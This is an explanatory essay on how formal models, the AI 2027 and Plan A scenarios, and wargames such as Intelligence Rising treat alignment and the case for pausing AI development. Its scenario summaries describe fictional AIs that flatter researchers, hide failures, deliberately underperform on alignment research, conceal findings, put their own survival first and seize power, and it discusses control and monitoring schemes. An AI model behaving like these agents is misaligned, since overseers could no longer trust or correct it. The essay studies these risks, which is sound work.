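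The AI Futures Project responds to the general worry about China by arguing that the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. Pacing could increase the lead if American companies used the time to improve their security, because China could then steal less. Gan's calculation keeps each rule in place whatever the follower does, so it does not test either possibility.

### Lost benefits and protected incumbents

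Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that slowing down could mean giving up economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. How much this matters depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay reduces it.

Bostrom considers the interests of people who are already alive. A simple calculation from their point of view supports an early delay under generous assumptions about AI's benefits. If a safe AI would prevent all deaths from the day the takeoff period ends, and the death rate until then is 1 percent a year, each month of delay leads to the deaths of 0.083 percent of the population. In Gan's baseline, a month's pause at the start removes 8.4 percent of the cumulative hazard, so the pause prevents more deaths than it causes if the full-speed risk is above about 1 percent. If safety research were ten times less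 productive, this threshold would be about 10 percent.

This comparison leaves out AI's other benefits, which would favour speed, and future generations, which would favour caution. It also applies only to the start of the takeoff period. A pause so late that it increases the risk leads to more deaths, both from the delay and from the added risk.

Slowing down would have smaller downsides if it affected only the most dangerous work. IFP recommends setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. People could benefit from medical and scientific uses of current models while companies developed stronger ones more slowly.

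Another objection is that pacing protects the companies that are already ahead. For Amodei, an advantage of coordinated pacing is that frontier developers could do safety work without giving up their commercial position. A smaller competitor might see this as a way to preserve the leaders' dominance. IFP therefore recommends against regulation likely to concentrate power in a few companies, but also against rules that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

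The choice of rule affects this danger. According to the AI Futures Project, fixed shares of computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, and auditors could check them. A risk cap relies more on judgment, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the assessment was biased. Gan's models don't show whether the extra safety is worth this danger, because they leave out harm from concentrated economic or political power.

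### If computing power keeps growing

A pause can also make later development faster. In Gan's baseline, computing power quadruples during a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period. Because of diminishing returns, a lab that then resumes its usual share of research at first moves only twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and by the end 35 percent faster. It finishes the takeoff period only about five months late.

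Gan finds that waiting can reduce the risk even if safety research produces nothing. Waiting with the weak first system adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, but the lab later spends less time with dangerous systems, which subtracts 0.20. The total risk falls by nearly 5 percentage points. Waiting without learning normally only adds exposure, but here it reduces risk because the lab does not return to its original pace.

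The result depends on the assumption that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one that reaches the same capability. According to Gan, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster development after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, if doubling the speed also doubled the danger of each advance, the faster restart would add about 0.28 in step risk in the case without learning. The pause would then raise the cumulative hazard by about 0.11 instead of lowering it by 0.17.

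The AI Futures Project worries most about a sudden restart after an international agreement, which could leave large amounts of computing power available. Its AI 2040 proposal therefore includes a mutual threat to destroy computing power. Limiting the share of computing power used for research after the pause would address the same problem. In Gan's 12-month schedule, the lab uses one eighth of its computing power for capability research when it restarts, so it advances no faster than it originally would have.

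## How do written scenarios decide whether alignment succeeds?

Scenario writers have to give a believable reason each AI turns out to be aligned or misaligned. They can include things that equations usually leave out, such as how a company discovers that its AI is lying. But a scenario follows a single path, so a reader who disagrees with one step can't work out how the rest would have changed, whereas they could change a number in Gan's equations and recalculate the result.

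The AI Futures Project has published two detailed scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a forecast with two endings. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, researchers produce an aligned AI in about three months. In *Plan A*, making superintelligence safe takes about ten years.

### Alignment work in *AI 2027*

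In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to help build the next. The company writes a document called the Spec, which describes how its AIs should behave, and trains them to follow it. Its researchers can't look inside an AI to check whether the training worked.

| Date | System | Alignment work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Training on the Spec and a search for behaviour that breaks it | Flatters researchers and sometimes hides failures in staged tests |
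| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Tests of whether it could escape and copy itself | Mostly aligned, but might be able to survive outside the company |
| April 2027 | Agent-3 | Existing training methods, followed by months of tests for hidden goals | Honest only where researchers can check its answers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Monitoring and testing by Agent-3 | Secretly works against the company |

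In AI 2027, alignment fails because OpenBrain mostly rewards its AIs for succeeding at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training rewards honesty. Outside a few easily checked subjects, the company can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. From March 2027, its newest AIs also stop writing out their reasoning in English and instead pass it along as long lists of numbers that people can't read.

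The tests of Agent-3 are ingenious but inconclusive. Researchers erase its memory and give it the same problem in a different form to see whether its answers agree. They also stage situations in which it seems to be unobserved. Agent-3 mostly behaves well, but they would expect that from both an aligned AI and a misaligned one waiting for a better opportunity.

Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research most likely to expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve its own goals. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been trying to fail. OpenBrain's leaders don't consider this proof, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

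### Where the two endings part

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 the AI, which by then controls the world economy, kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

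In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's researchers use that time to stop the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories and then question isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict each other, and the researchers learn that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand an AI from its inner workings and has hidden the results. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without people noticing. Researchers try different ways of training it and read its thoughts to see which parts of the Spec it has adopted. By January 2028 this work has produced Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-2 helps people oversee Safer-3, a stronger AI whose thoughts they can't read themselves, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

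Four months are enough mainly because AIs do most of the research. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, so if alignment research speeds up equally, two months with Safer-1 produce more than three years of progress at the normal pace. Two months with Agent-4 might have produced very little, because it was sabotaging the research.

Readable reasoning carries a large alignment tax, because OpenBrain loses the 70-fold research speedup that Agent-4 had provided. OpenBrain can accept this loss because the US government shuts down the advanced AI projects of five American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

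In the slowdown ending, alignment is first a milestone, which OpenBrain reaches with Safer-2. It then becomes a moving threshold, which each aligned AI raises by helping to align the next. The outcome depends on Safer-2 receiving "a better training environment that incentivizes the right goals and principles this time". The scenario explains how researchers look for this environment, but the writers decided that they would find one within weeks.

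The race ending also requires solving alignment, because Agent-4 has to make Agent-5 serve its goals. AI 2027 describes this as a difficult technical problem that Agent-4 is able to solve. Both endings therefore assume that AIs at about this level can solve alignment within months, and they differ in whose goals the next AI receives. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder has reason to doubt both endings, because Agent-4 might not risk building a successor it couldn't control.

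The group wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step. For the slowdown ending, it looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future in which people stay in control. Because the group chose that outcome in advance, the ending is not evidence that a four-month slowdown would probably work. The group says the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although it considers slowing down a better choice than racing.

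The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a harsher judgment. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the forecast but considers only the race ending realistic, and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers can't be sure they have succeeded. AIs wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 passed, and some researchers beg for more time. Readers don't learn that Safer-4's training worked until it mentions this in negotiations with DeepCent's misaligned AI.

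### Ten years instead of four months

In *Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The United States and China agree to regulate AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

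The two countries monitor each other's large data centres. Companies must publish how they train their AIs, though not the trained models themselves. Outside researchers can then check and improve alignment methods, and competitors can catch up, so companies gain less from racing.

Development first stops for about six months in 2029, while the countries set up their monitoring. They then raise a shared limit on capability step by step. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession, they almost completely halt further improvement. Companies can still run more copies of these AIs, and computing power keeps growing.

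Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of both scenarios, explained in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours how alignment would proceed (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The first stage is control, meaning precautions that should work even if the AIs are misaligned. AIs from several companies watch every AI at work, and teams try to defeat this monitoring so that others can strengthen it. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for human-level AIs, because human experts can still judge whether an AI has done a task properly.

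In the second stage, researchers change the training, study the effects and redesign AIs to make their reasoning easier to read. After a few years, they have expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative as far as anyone can tell. These AIs might still behave differently in untested situations, but they can do alignment research without trying to sabotage it. In the third stage, an enormous number of them therefore look for a more reliable solution, perhaps a new kind of AI whose good behaviour mathematicians can prove. People allow superintelligence only after they have this solution.

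*Plan A* represents safety as a threshold, a stock of knowledge and a milestone. The halt begins while AI is still below the threshold, which is the highest capability that control can handle. During the halt, research adds to the stock of knowledge. The halt ends when researchers reach the milestone, a reliable way to align superintelligence. If they take longer than expected, the countries can extend the halt, so harder alignment leads to a longer delay rather than directly to catastrophe. The happy outcome in 2040 depends on Kokotajlo's judgment that "probably there is a robust solution" and that the expert-level AIs would find it.

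Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion such AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years. But so much labour might achieve less than its size suggests. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which amounts to the thinking time of 15 million people. Yet they speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold, because experiments require scarce computing power. The same shortage could slow alignment research, as could the need for people to check the results.

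### The alignment roadmap

The alignment roadmap, a supplement to *Plan A*, gives more technical detail but covers a less favourable situation called Plan C, in which a careful company leads its competitors by between one month and a year. The roadmap describes itself as a very rough draft. A summary by another writer, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, divides it into four phases.

| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
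|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safety methods while AI is too weak to pose a major threat by itself |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive | Guards against AIs that scheme and gets as much useful safety work from them as possible |
| Pause | AI is capable enough to run AI development and safety research | Stops increasing general capability and spends most of its lead on alignment |
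| After the handoff | The company trusts its AIs enough to put them in charge | Lets the AIs align their successors and deal with competitors |

The company pauses late because the roadmap predicts that the knowledge gained in a month, *m* in Gan's condition for a worthwhile pause, will rise with capability. The roadmap also relies on control to keep the state risk of waiting, *w*, fairly low. If control turned out to be less effective, an earlier pause would look better.

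The roadmap also defines a limit on how capable AI can become before people can no longer control it. The pause is safest if AI can take over safety research before reaching that limit. If alignment depends on difficult ideas whose quality is hard to check, AI may need to be much more capable to do this research, perhaps too capable to control. The authors would then accept some risk of losing control to get more time working with stronger AIs. They consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a lead of a few months leaves too little time.

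### How hard is alignment, and how long should a halt last?

Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take more than a few months and probably more than a year. If people did all the research themselves, even ten years would probably not be enough. A misaligned AI can hide its goals until it is too late, so ordinary trial and error doesn't reveal every failure. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to retrain their systems. Safe designs may be several times less efficient. In *Plan A*, growth in computing power would make up for a tenfold loss of efficiency within a year or two.

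Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out *Plan A* very well, but he does not expect the world to solve it in time. These views fit *Plan A* much better than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, in which countries allow existing AIs but ban the development of new ones for much longer. Kokotajlo sympathises with this plan and prefers it to a race. The main objection is that the ban would eventually collapse and development would resume at full speed. A secret project could also overtake everyone else during a complete halt, whereas under *Plan A* the monitored companies can stay ahead of it. *Plan A* also provides many of AI's benefits sooner. Kokotajlo would have a strong reason to favour something closer to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep such agreements for decades.

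MIRI proposed an international agreement of this kind in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could continue to use existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue safely, and the proposal doesn't predict when that would be. It assumes that researchers can't yet make stronger AI safe, so it has no stage in which expert-level AIs solve the problem for them.

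MIRI's researchers expect *Plan A* to fail before that stage, according to Kokotajlo. They think decision-makers would approve AIs that only seemed aligned, and such AIs could then sabotage the search for a reliable solution. Kokotajlo also considers mistaken approval by regulators the most likely way for *Plan A* to fail, especially in its early years. The two sides disagree about how likely this failure is, which depends on whether people can tell a truly aligned expert-level AI from a deceptive one.

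### Objections to a ten-year slowdown

*Plan A* mainly regulates large data centres, so researchers elsewhere could keep looking for more efficient algorithms. If they found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, monitoring large data centres would no longer help, and the publication rule could spread the discovery. Supporters reply that most progress in algorithms depends on large experiments, and that companies have less reason to look for improvements they can't keep secret.

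This reply suggests that progress would be slower, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to *Plan A*, accepts in *Introducing Plan A* that an agreement between distrustful countries becomes impossible once ordinary academic computers can train dangerous AI. MIRI's proposal addresses the problem more directly by banning dangerous research, but inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as buildings.

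Another variant, which 80,000 Hours attributes to Tom Davidson, would restrict the growth of computing power but let algorithms improve. If the agreement collapsed, developers would not have a large stock of new chips ready for a sudden race. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but points out that although people can destroy chips, they can't uninvent an algorithm.

Agreements can also break down before researchers finish their work on alignment. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Even a country that appeared to comply might hide about 1.5 percent of its existing AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with that many chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. For both reasons, *Plan A* aims to finish within about a decade.

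The choice between the plans depends on political stability. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting 30. That favours *Plan A*, provided that ten years are enough. But if a complete halt had only a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years. A halt might be easier to maintain because inspectors could recognise violations more easily, or harder because countries would give up more economic growth, but nobody has measured either effect.

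Alignment may also turn out to be easy, in which case a decade's delay would postpone superintelligence for little gain in safety. Kokotajlo replies that expert-level AI would already transform the economy, with output roughly doubling every year, and that a slowdown would make it harder for one company or government to seize power. The first reply depends on the growth forecast, because people would lose more by waiting for superintelligence if expert-level AI brought much less growth. Researchers would also find it hard to tell that alignment was easy, because reassuring test results could be as inconclusive as Agent-3's.

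*AI 2027* acknowledges that if AIs still reason in mostly honest, readable English when they automate AI research, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes more hopeful. In July 2026, Kokotajlo said that written reasoning was still the default.

### When a story passes for an estimate

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although Kokotajlo and Lifland described the scenario as "something like our mode", meaning that its timing was roughly what they thought most likely. Their median dates, which gave even odds of faster or slower progress, were later. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to prevent this misunderstanding. *AI 2027* also warned that development during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

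A reader who finds every step in a scenario believable can easily overestimate the chance that all of them succeed. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the researchers must catch Agent-4, persuade the committee, understand the hidden research, build a capable AI with readable thoughts, find better training methods and keep each new AI aligned. If each of these six steps had an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would have a 26 percent chance. The chance of solving alignment could be higher, because other routes might also work.

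*AI 2027* argues that concrete stories reveal questions that an abstract forecast would hide. It was developed with the help of about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it invited others to write competing scenarios. Specific claims also let readers check later who was right. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they don't show how likely any particular ending is.

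*Plan A* gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt it or something similar. Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15 percent that the plan, if adopted, would still end in total catastrophe. Together, these guesses imply a chance of roughly 4 to 17 percent that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

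## How do role-playing games decide whether alignment succeeds?

In a tabletop exercise, also called a wargame or role-playing game, people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems. Nobody knows in advance what the others will do, whereas in a written scenario the writers choose everyone's actions. Rules, dice or a facilitator (or "game master") determine the results, and the facilitator describes how the world has changed before each new round.

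Players can often choose how much effort to put into safety, but the designer or the facilitator decides how much that effort achieves.

### Safety in *Intelligence Rising*

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to advanced AI. The game is meant to let decision-makers test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

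*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the project's first two years, which included more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the early games players could attempt anything, and the results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked. One game's story ended in 2035 with reports that somebody had built AGI, and the sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

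The designers then added rules for AI research. Eight players represent the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent" to spend on research or products, and basic technologies unlock more advanced ones. By 2024, the facilitators could draw on 43 games played over four years.

According to the players' guide, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, such as AGI. It also wins if its military, diplomatic, cyber or financial strength stays three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops a transformative technology with "insufficient safety measures". The guide does not define "insufficient", so the facilitator has to judge. In one online game, the facilitator rolled a ten-sided die to decide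 whether the final system was safe.

### What a unit of safety effort buys in one turn

In each round, a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and assigns all its talent to projects. Each unit of talent gives a project one six-sided die, and a 5 or 6 is a success. Suppose a company divides four units between a more capable AI and a safety measure, and one success completes a project. A project with *n* dice then succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup>.

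| Talent on capability | Talent on safety | Capability project succeeds | Safety project succeeds | Capability succeeds but safety fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% | 33% | 47% |
| 2 | 2 | 56% | 56% | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 70% | 10% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The first unit that the company moves to safety gives it a 33 percent chance of a new safety measure and lowers the chance of a more capable AI by only 10 percentage points. The second unit raises the chance of a safety measure by another 22 points and lowers the chance of a more capable AI by another 15.

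However, a company that holds back alone hardly slows the race. If two companies each put four units into the same advance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent. If one of them moves two units to safety, that chance falls to 91 percent, and if both do, it falls to 80 percent.

Safety work in the game uses talent that could have gone into capability, but completed safety measures stay on the board and accumulate. The final judgment of whether they are sufficient uses either a threshold or a probability, depending on the facilitator.

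### How players use their talent

Avin and colleagues report that in almost all games with the research rules, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused harm. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the designers' later finding that technology companies in the games generally race, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead.

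Players also cooperate on safety, and Avin and colleagues found that a good outcome for every player often required it. Cooperation is easier to establish early in the game, or when players recognise a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States.

The rules encourage some of this racing. A team can win by being the first to develop a transformative technology safely, but the guide includes no shared victory for teams that agree not to build it. One player, who had helped negotiate an international safety agreement that later collapsed, complained about the lack of a shared victory. The games are better evidence of how people behave when being first is rewarded than of how strong that reward is in reality.

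### A safety check with published odds

*Press Your Luck*, a game published on the forum LessWrong, has an explicit rule for the last step. Players improve computer programs that have separate scores for power and safety, and eventually one program takes over the world. Somebody then rolls a six-sided die and adds 3. If the total is higher than the exponent of the program's safety score, everybody loses. (A score of 10<sup>6</sup>, for example, has an exponent of 6.)

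The table shows the chance of survival under this rule and under a harder version that adds 5 instead of 3.

| Exponent of the safety score | Chance of survival, adding 3 | Chance of survival, adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% |
| 7 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 67% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

Under the published rule, safety work does not raise the chance of survival until the exponent passes 3. Each further point adds about 17 percentage points, up to an exponent of 9, where the danger disappears. Each point requires multiplying the safety score by the same factor, so later points take much larger increases.

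Changing the 3 to a 5 makes alignment harder. Players with an exponent of 7 would then survive a third of the time instead of two thirds, even if they made the same choices. A designer could make the game more hopeful or more frightening in a few seconds by changing this number.

### The exercise based on *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team runs an exercise in which a participant plays the AI. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the American president, and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*.

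In one session, Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to determine its values. A bad roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. In other sessions, the AI player has drawn goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. The probability of alignment is therefore fixed when the game begins, but players can still affect what happens next, for example by retraining the AI or refusing to deploy it.

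Other players may not know the AI's values, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. In one session, an aligned AI repeatedly announced that it was holding back its abilities. The other players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned, but the person playing it said afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition. In another session, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build much stronger successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 takes that risk and succeeds.

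Endings vary with the starting conditions. In a session modelled on *Plan A*, a competent and worried American government negotiated a long pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, the American side behaved roughly as the players expected it to in reality, and the AIs won easily. China had too little computing power and influence to push through a treaty, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. American companies' safety tests also missed the AI's desire for power, because they mostly checked for flagrant misconduct that this AI would have avoided.

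These two results show how much can depend on which government wants a pause, but one session of each exercise can't show how often either ending would occur. The exercises also don't independently confirm *AI 2027*, because the AI Futures Project had used tabletop exercises to develop that scenario and Adler's session used its pace of progress.

A person playing a superintelligence also has only human intelligence, and Adler expected a real superintelligence to make better plans. One reader of a game designer's blog post suggested having a large online audience play the AI together, which would at least let it do more at once than a single player could. Games can also overstate an AI's abilities. In the session with the worried Chinese government, the AIs gained much of their influence by persuading people, and one participant doubted that real systems would be so persuasive.

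### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and narrower, each lasting two hours and covering a single crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, in which players played a committee of the president's most senior security advisers and recommended a response. Players can't carry out years of alignment research in such a short exercise, so they have to deal with whatever AI the scenario gives them. The format can be used to test whether officials know whom to call and what powers they have, but not to compare an easy alignment problem with a hard one.

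RAND has also run exercises with people who might face such decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in an AI-related crisis.

### Language models as umpires and players

Human-run games are slow to prepare. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* lists other problems, including a lack of experts to play the Chinese government and the effort of varying the chance that the AI turns out aligned. The paper presents a tool called grim, built to run more games. Players type their actions into a chat, a set of language-model calls generates possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the program picks one at random. Another language model turns the result into a story.

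Using a language model instead of a facilitator makes it easy to repeat a game under different assumptions. But if a player tries to align an AI, the model guesses the chance of success, just as a facilitator would. Players can also set the difficulty themselves by telling grim to treat a statement as true. Repeating the game therefore doesn't measure how difficult alignment is.

Language models can also replace the players. *AGI Multi Agent Alignment Simulation* describes a simulation for studying whether rival labs can keep their safety commitments under competitive pressure. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés took part in an exercise about an imaginary Arctic crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes it as a test of whether AI could credibly play a state. A credible AI opponent could take the unfilled role of the Chinese government. However,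 some of the language models that Pham and colleagues tested lost track of a much simpler race game.

### What can people learn from these games?

Some evidence supports role-play as a way to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people, including experts, predicted the outcomes of conflicts very badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles did much better. That research concerned how people behave in conflicts, which players can act out, but they can't reproduce the inner workings of a future AI.

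In the online game with the failed agreement, the American team had agreed to let Alphabet secretly research cyber weapons, to stop China from winning. Alphabet began developing AGI instead, reasoning that if anyone was going to build it, the company that had done the most safety research should. A member of the American team had two minutes to react and thought of sending in the military only when it was too late. China attacked Alphabet, and the United States answered with nuclear weapons. Players can discover problems like this in a game, and a real government could decide in advance what it would do if a company broke such an agreement, though the game is not a forecast.

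*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise argues that games can't predict the future but can expose trade-offs and rare, severe events. Avin and colleagues consider surprising endings a strength for this reason, and they ask players to occasionally take unlikely actions.

It is hard to learn how common an outcome is from a few games. An outcome with a 50 percent chance would occur in all four runs of an exercise about 6 percent of the time. Running more games with the same rules and mix of players would fix this problem for human choices, but not for alignment. If the dice make the AI misaligned two times in three, about two thirds of a thousand games will begin with a misaligned AI, however likely misalignment is in real systems.

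The choice of players can also bias the results. Many volunteers for these games already worry about AI, and few have run a company or a government. Avin and colleagues found that players often had some idea of what an American president wants but much less idea of what the head of an AI lab wants. They give players descriptions of each role and say that players who arrive knowing more get more from the game. Officials, like those in RAND's European exercises, know their own jobs better, though they may be more careful about what they say in front of colleagues.

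A facilitator's beliefs matter most when a game has few rules. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a test of The Endgame, a game for about 40 people in which companies could release a new model just by declaring it, and the game master decided what followed. Some players were unsure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or criminals using a powerful tool. One person who had played both this game and the *AI 2027* exercise wanted to trust the simulation's response to creative strategies, but felt that both games depended on hurried rulings.

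More detailed rules would make those rulings consistent, but the rules can still reflect the designer's beliefs. The critique proposes a version in which the AI team becomes almost unstoppable once it is strong enough, on the grounds that a balanced contest would be a poor guide to reality. That may be right, but players losing to the AI under those rules would not be evidence for it.

Avin and colleagues partly address this problem. Their facilitators follow AI research closely, and after each game they reveal anything that was hidden and ask players to record where they disagree with a ruling. They also tell players that the game assumes unusually fast progress. Designers could go further by running the same game several times with similar players, changing only whether the AI is aligned. If players approved the misaligned AI as often as the aligned one, the designers would learn that players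 couldn't tell the two apart with the tests the game allowed.

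## How much does the advice change when only the treatment of alignment changes?

Models of the AI race differ in their players and payoffs as well as in how they treat alignment, so their published results don't show which disagreements come from the treatment of alignment. A small worked example can isolate that effect by modeling the same race with all four representations of alignment and comparing what happens in each if every developer waits a year.

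### The same race in four versions

In each version, racing immediately carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.693. The example assumes that all developers wait together and nobody cheats. They wait before the dangerous part of development begins, then race exactly as they would have without the delay. The example also assumes that computing power doesn't grow while they wait, and it ignores AI's benefits and any danger that remains once development is complete.

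The game by Armstrong and colleagues treats safety as a cost. With two teams that don't know their capabilities, µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the risk is 1 − µ/(*en*) = 1 − 1/2, or 50 percent. Time does not appear in this formula, so a delay matters only if it changes µ, *e* or the number of teams, *n*. If the teams became friendlier during a year's delay and enmity fell to 0.75, the risk would be 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. If a third team caught up instead, the risk would be 1 − 1/3, or 67 percent.

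With a fixed probability, the risk is 50 percent whenever developers build the AI.

For the threshold, suppose that development takes 24 months at full speed and starts exactly at the safety threshold, which rises half as fast (*g* = 0.5). The hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.0289 a month. Developers who race immediately are above it for all 24 months, so their cumulative hazard is 24 × 0.0289 = 0.693. If they wait 12 months, the threshold moves ahead by 12 × 0.5 = 6 months' worth of development. Once they race, they close that gap by half a month's worth each month, so they spend 12 months below the threshold and the other 12 above it. Their cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.0289 = 0.347, and the risk is 1 − e<sup>−0.347</sup>, or 29 percent. If they wait two years, they reach the threshold only at the end of development, so the risk is zero.

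If alignment research is modeled as a stock, Gan's baseline yield of 0.086 a month means that a year of research multiplies the later hazard by 0.356. In a race with a 50 percent risk, this lowers the cumulative hazard from 0.693 to 0.247, a risk of 22 percent. Two years lower it to 0.088, a risk of 8 percent. These figures omit the state risk during the wait. If Gan's hazards are halved to fit the 50 percent race, a year with the first system adds only 0.009 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the risk by less than one percentage point. If that system instead had a hazard of about 6 percent a month, the exposure would cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

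| Representation | Race now | Wait one year | Wait two years | Wait one year, with safety progress half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50% | 50%, unless µ, *e* or *n* changes | 50%, unless µ, *e* or *n* changes | No safety progress in the model |
| Fixed probability | 50% | 50% | 50% | No safety progress in the model |
| Threshold | 50% | 29% | 0% | 44% |
| Stock | 50% | 22% | 8% | 34% |

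The last column keeps the risk of racing immediately at 50 percent and halves only the speed of the threshold or the safety yield.

People who assume a threshold and people who assume a stock would both support this delay, but they could disagree about its length. With the threshold, the first year lowers the risk by 21 percentage points and the second by 29. With the stock, the first year lowers it by 28 points and the second by 14, so a short delay brings most of the benefit. This difference depends on assuming a constant hazard above the threshold. If the hazard grew in proportion to the distance above the threshold, one year of delay would lower the risk to 16 percent, and the first year would be more valuable than the second, as with the stock.

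A badly timed pause can do harm even when safety improves with time. If the developers in the threshold version race for 12 months and then pause for a year, the threshold reaches the level of their existing systems only as they resume, so those systems are dangerous throughout the pause. The developers spend 36 months in danger instead of 24, and the risk rises to 65 percent.

A threshold and a stock can also be extreme cases of the same model. The essay *safety tax functions* replaces the single line between safe and unsafe with a contour for each level of risk, showing how much safety work is needed to stay at that level as capability grows. If the contours are close together, a little more safety work takes a developer from great danger to near safety, much as at a threshold. If they are far apart, more safety work lowers the risk gradually, as in a stock.

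### One set of values, several recommendations

Bostrom (2026) makes the same comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper considers only people who are already alive, who can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would lower their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

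In the simplest version, the probability of catastrophe, *P*, is fixed, and the only choice is whether to launch now or never. Launching increases life expectancy if 1,400 × (1 − *P*) is more than 40, which is true for any *P* below 97 percent.

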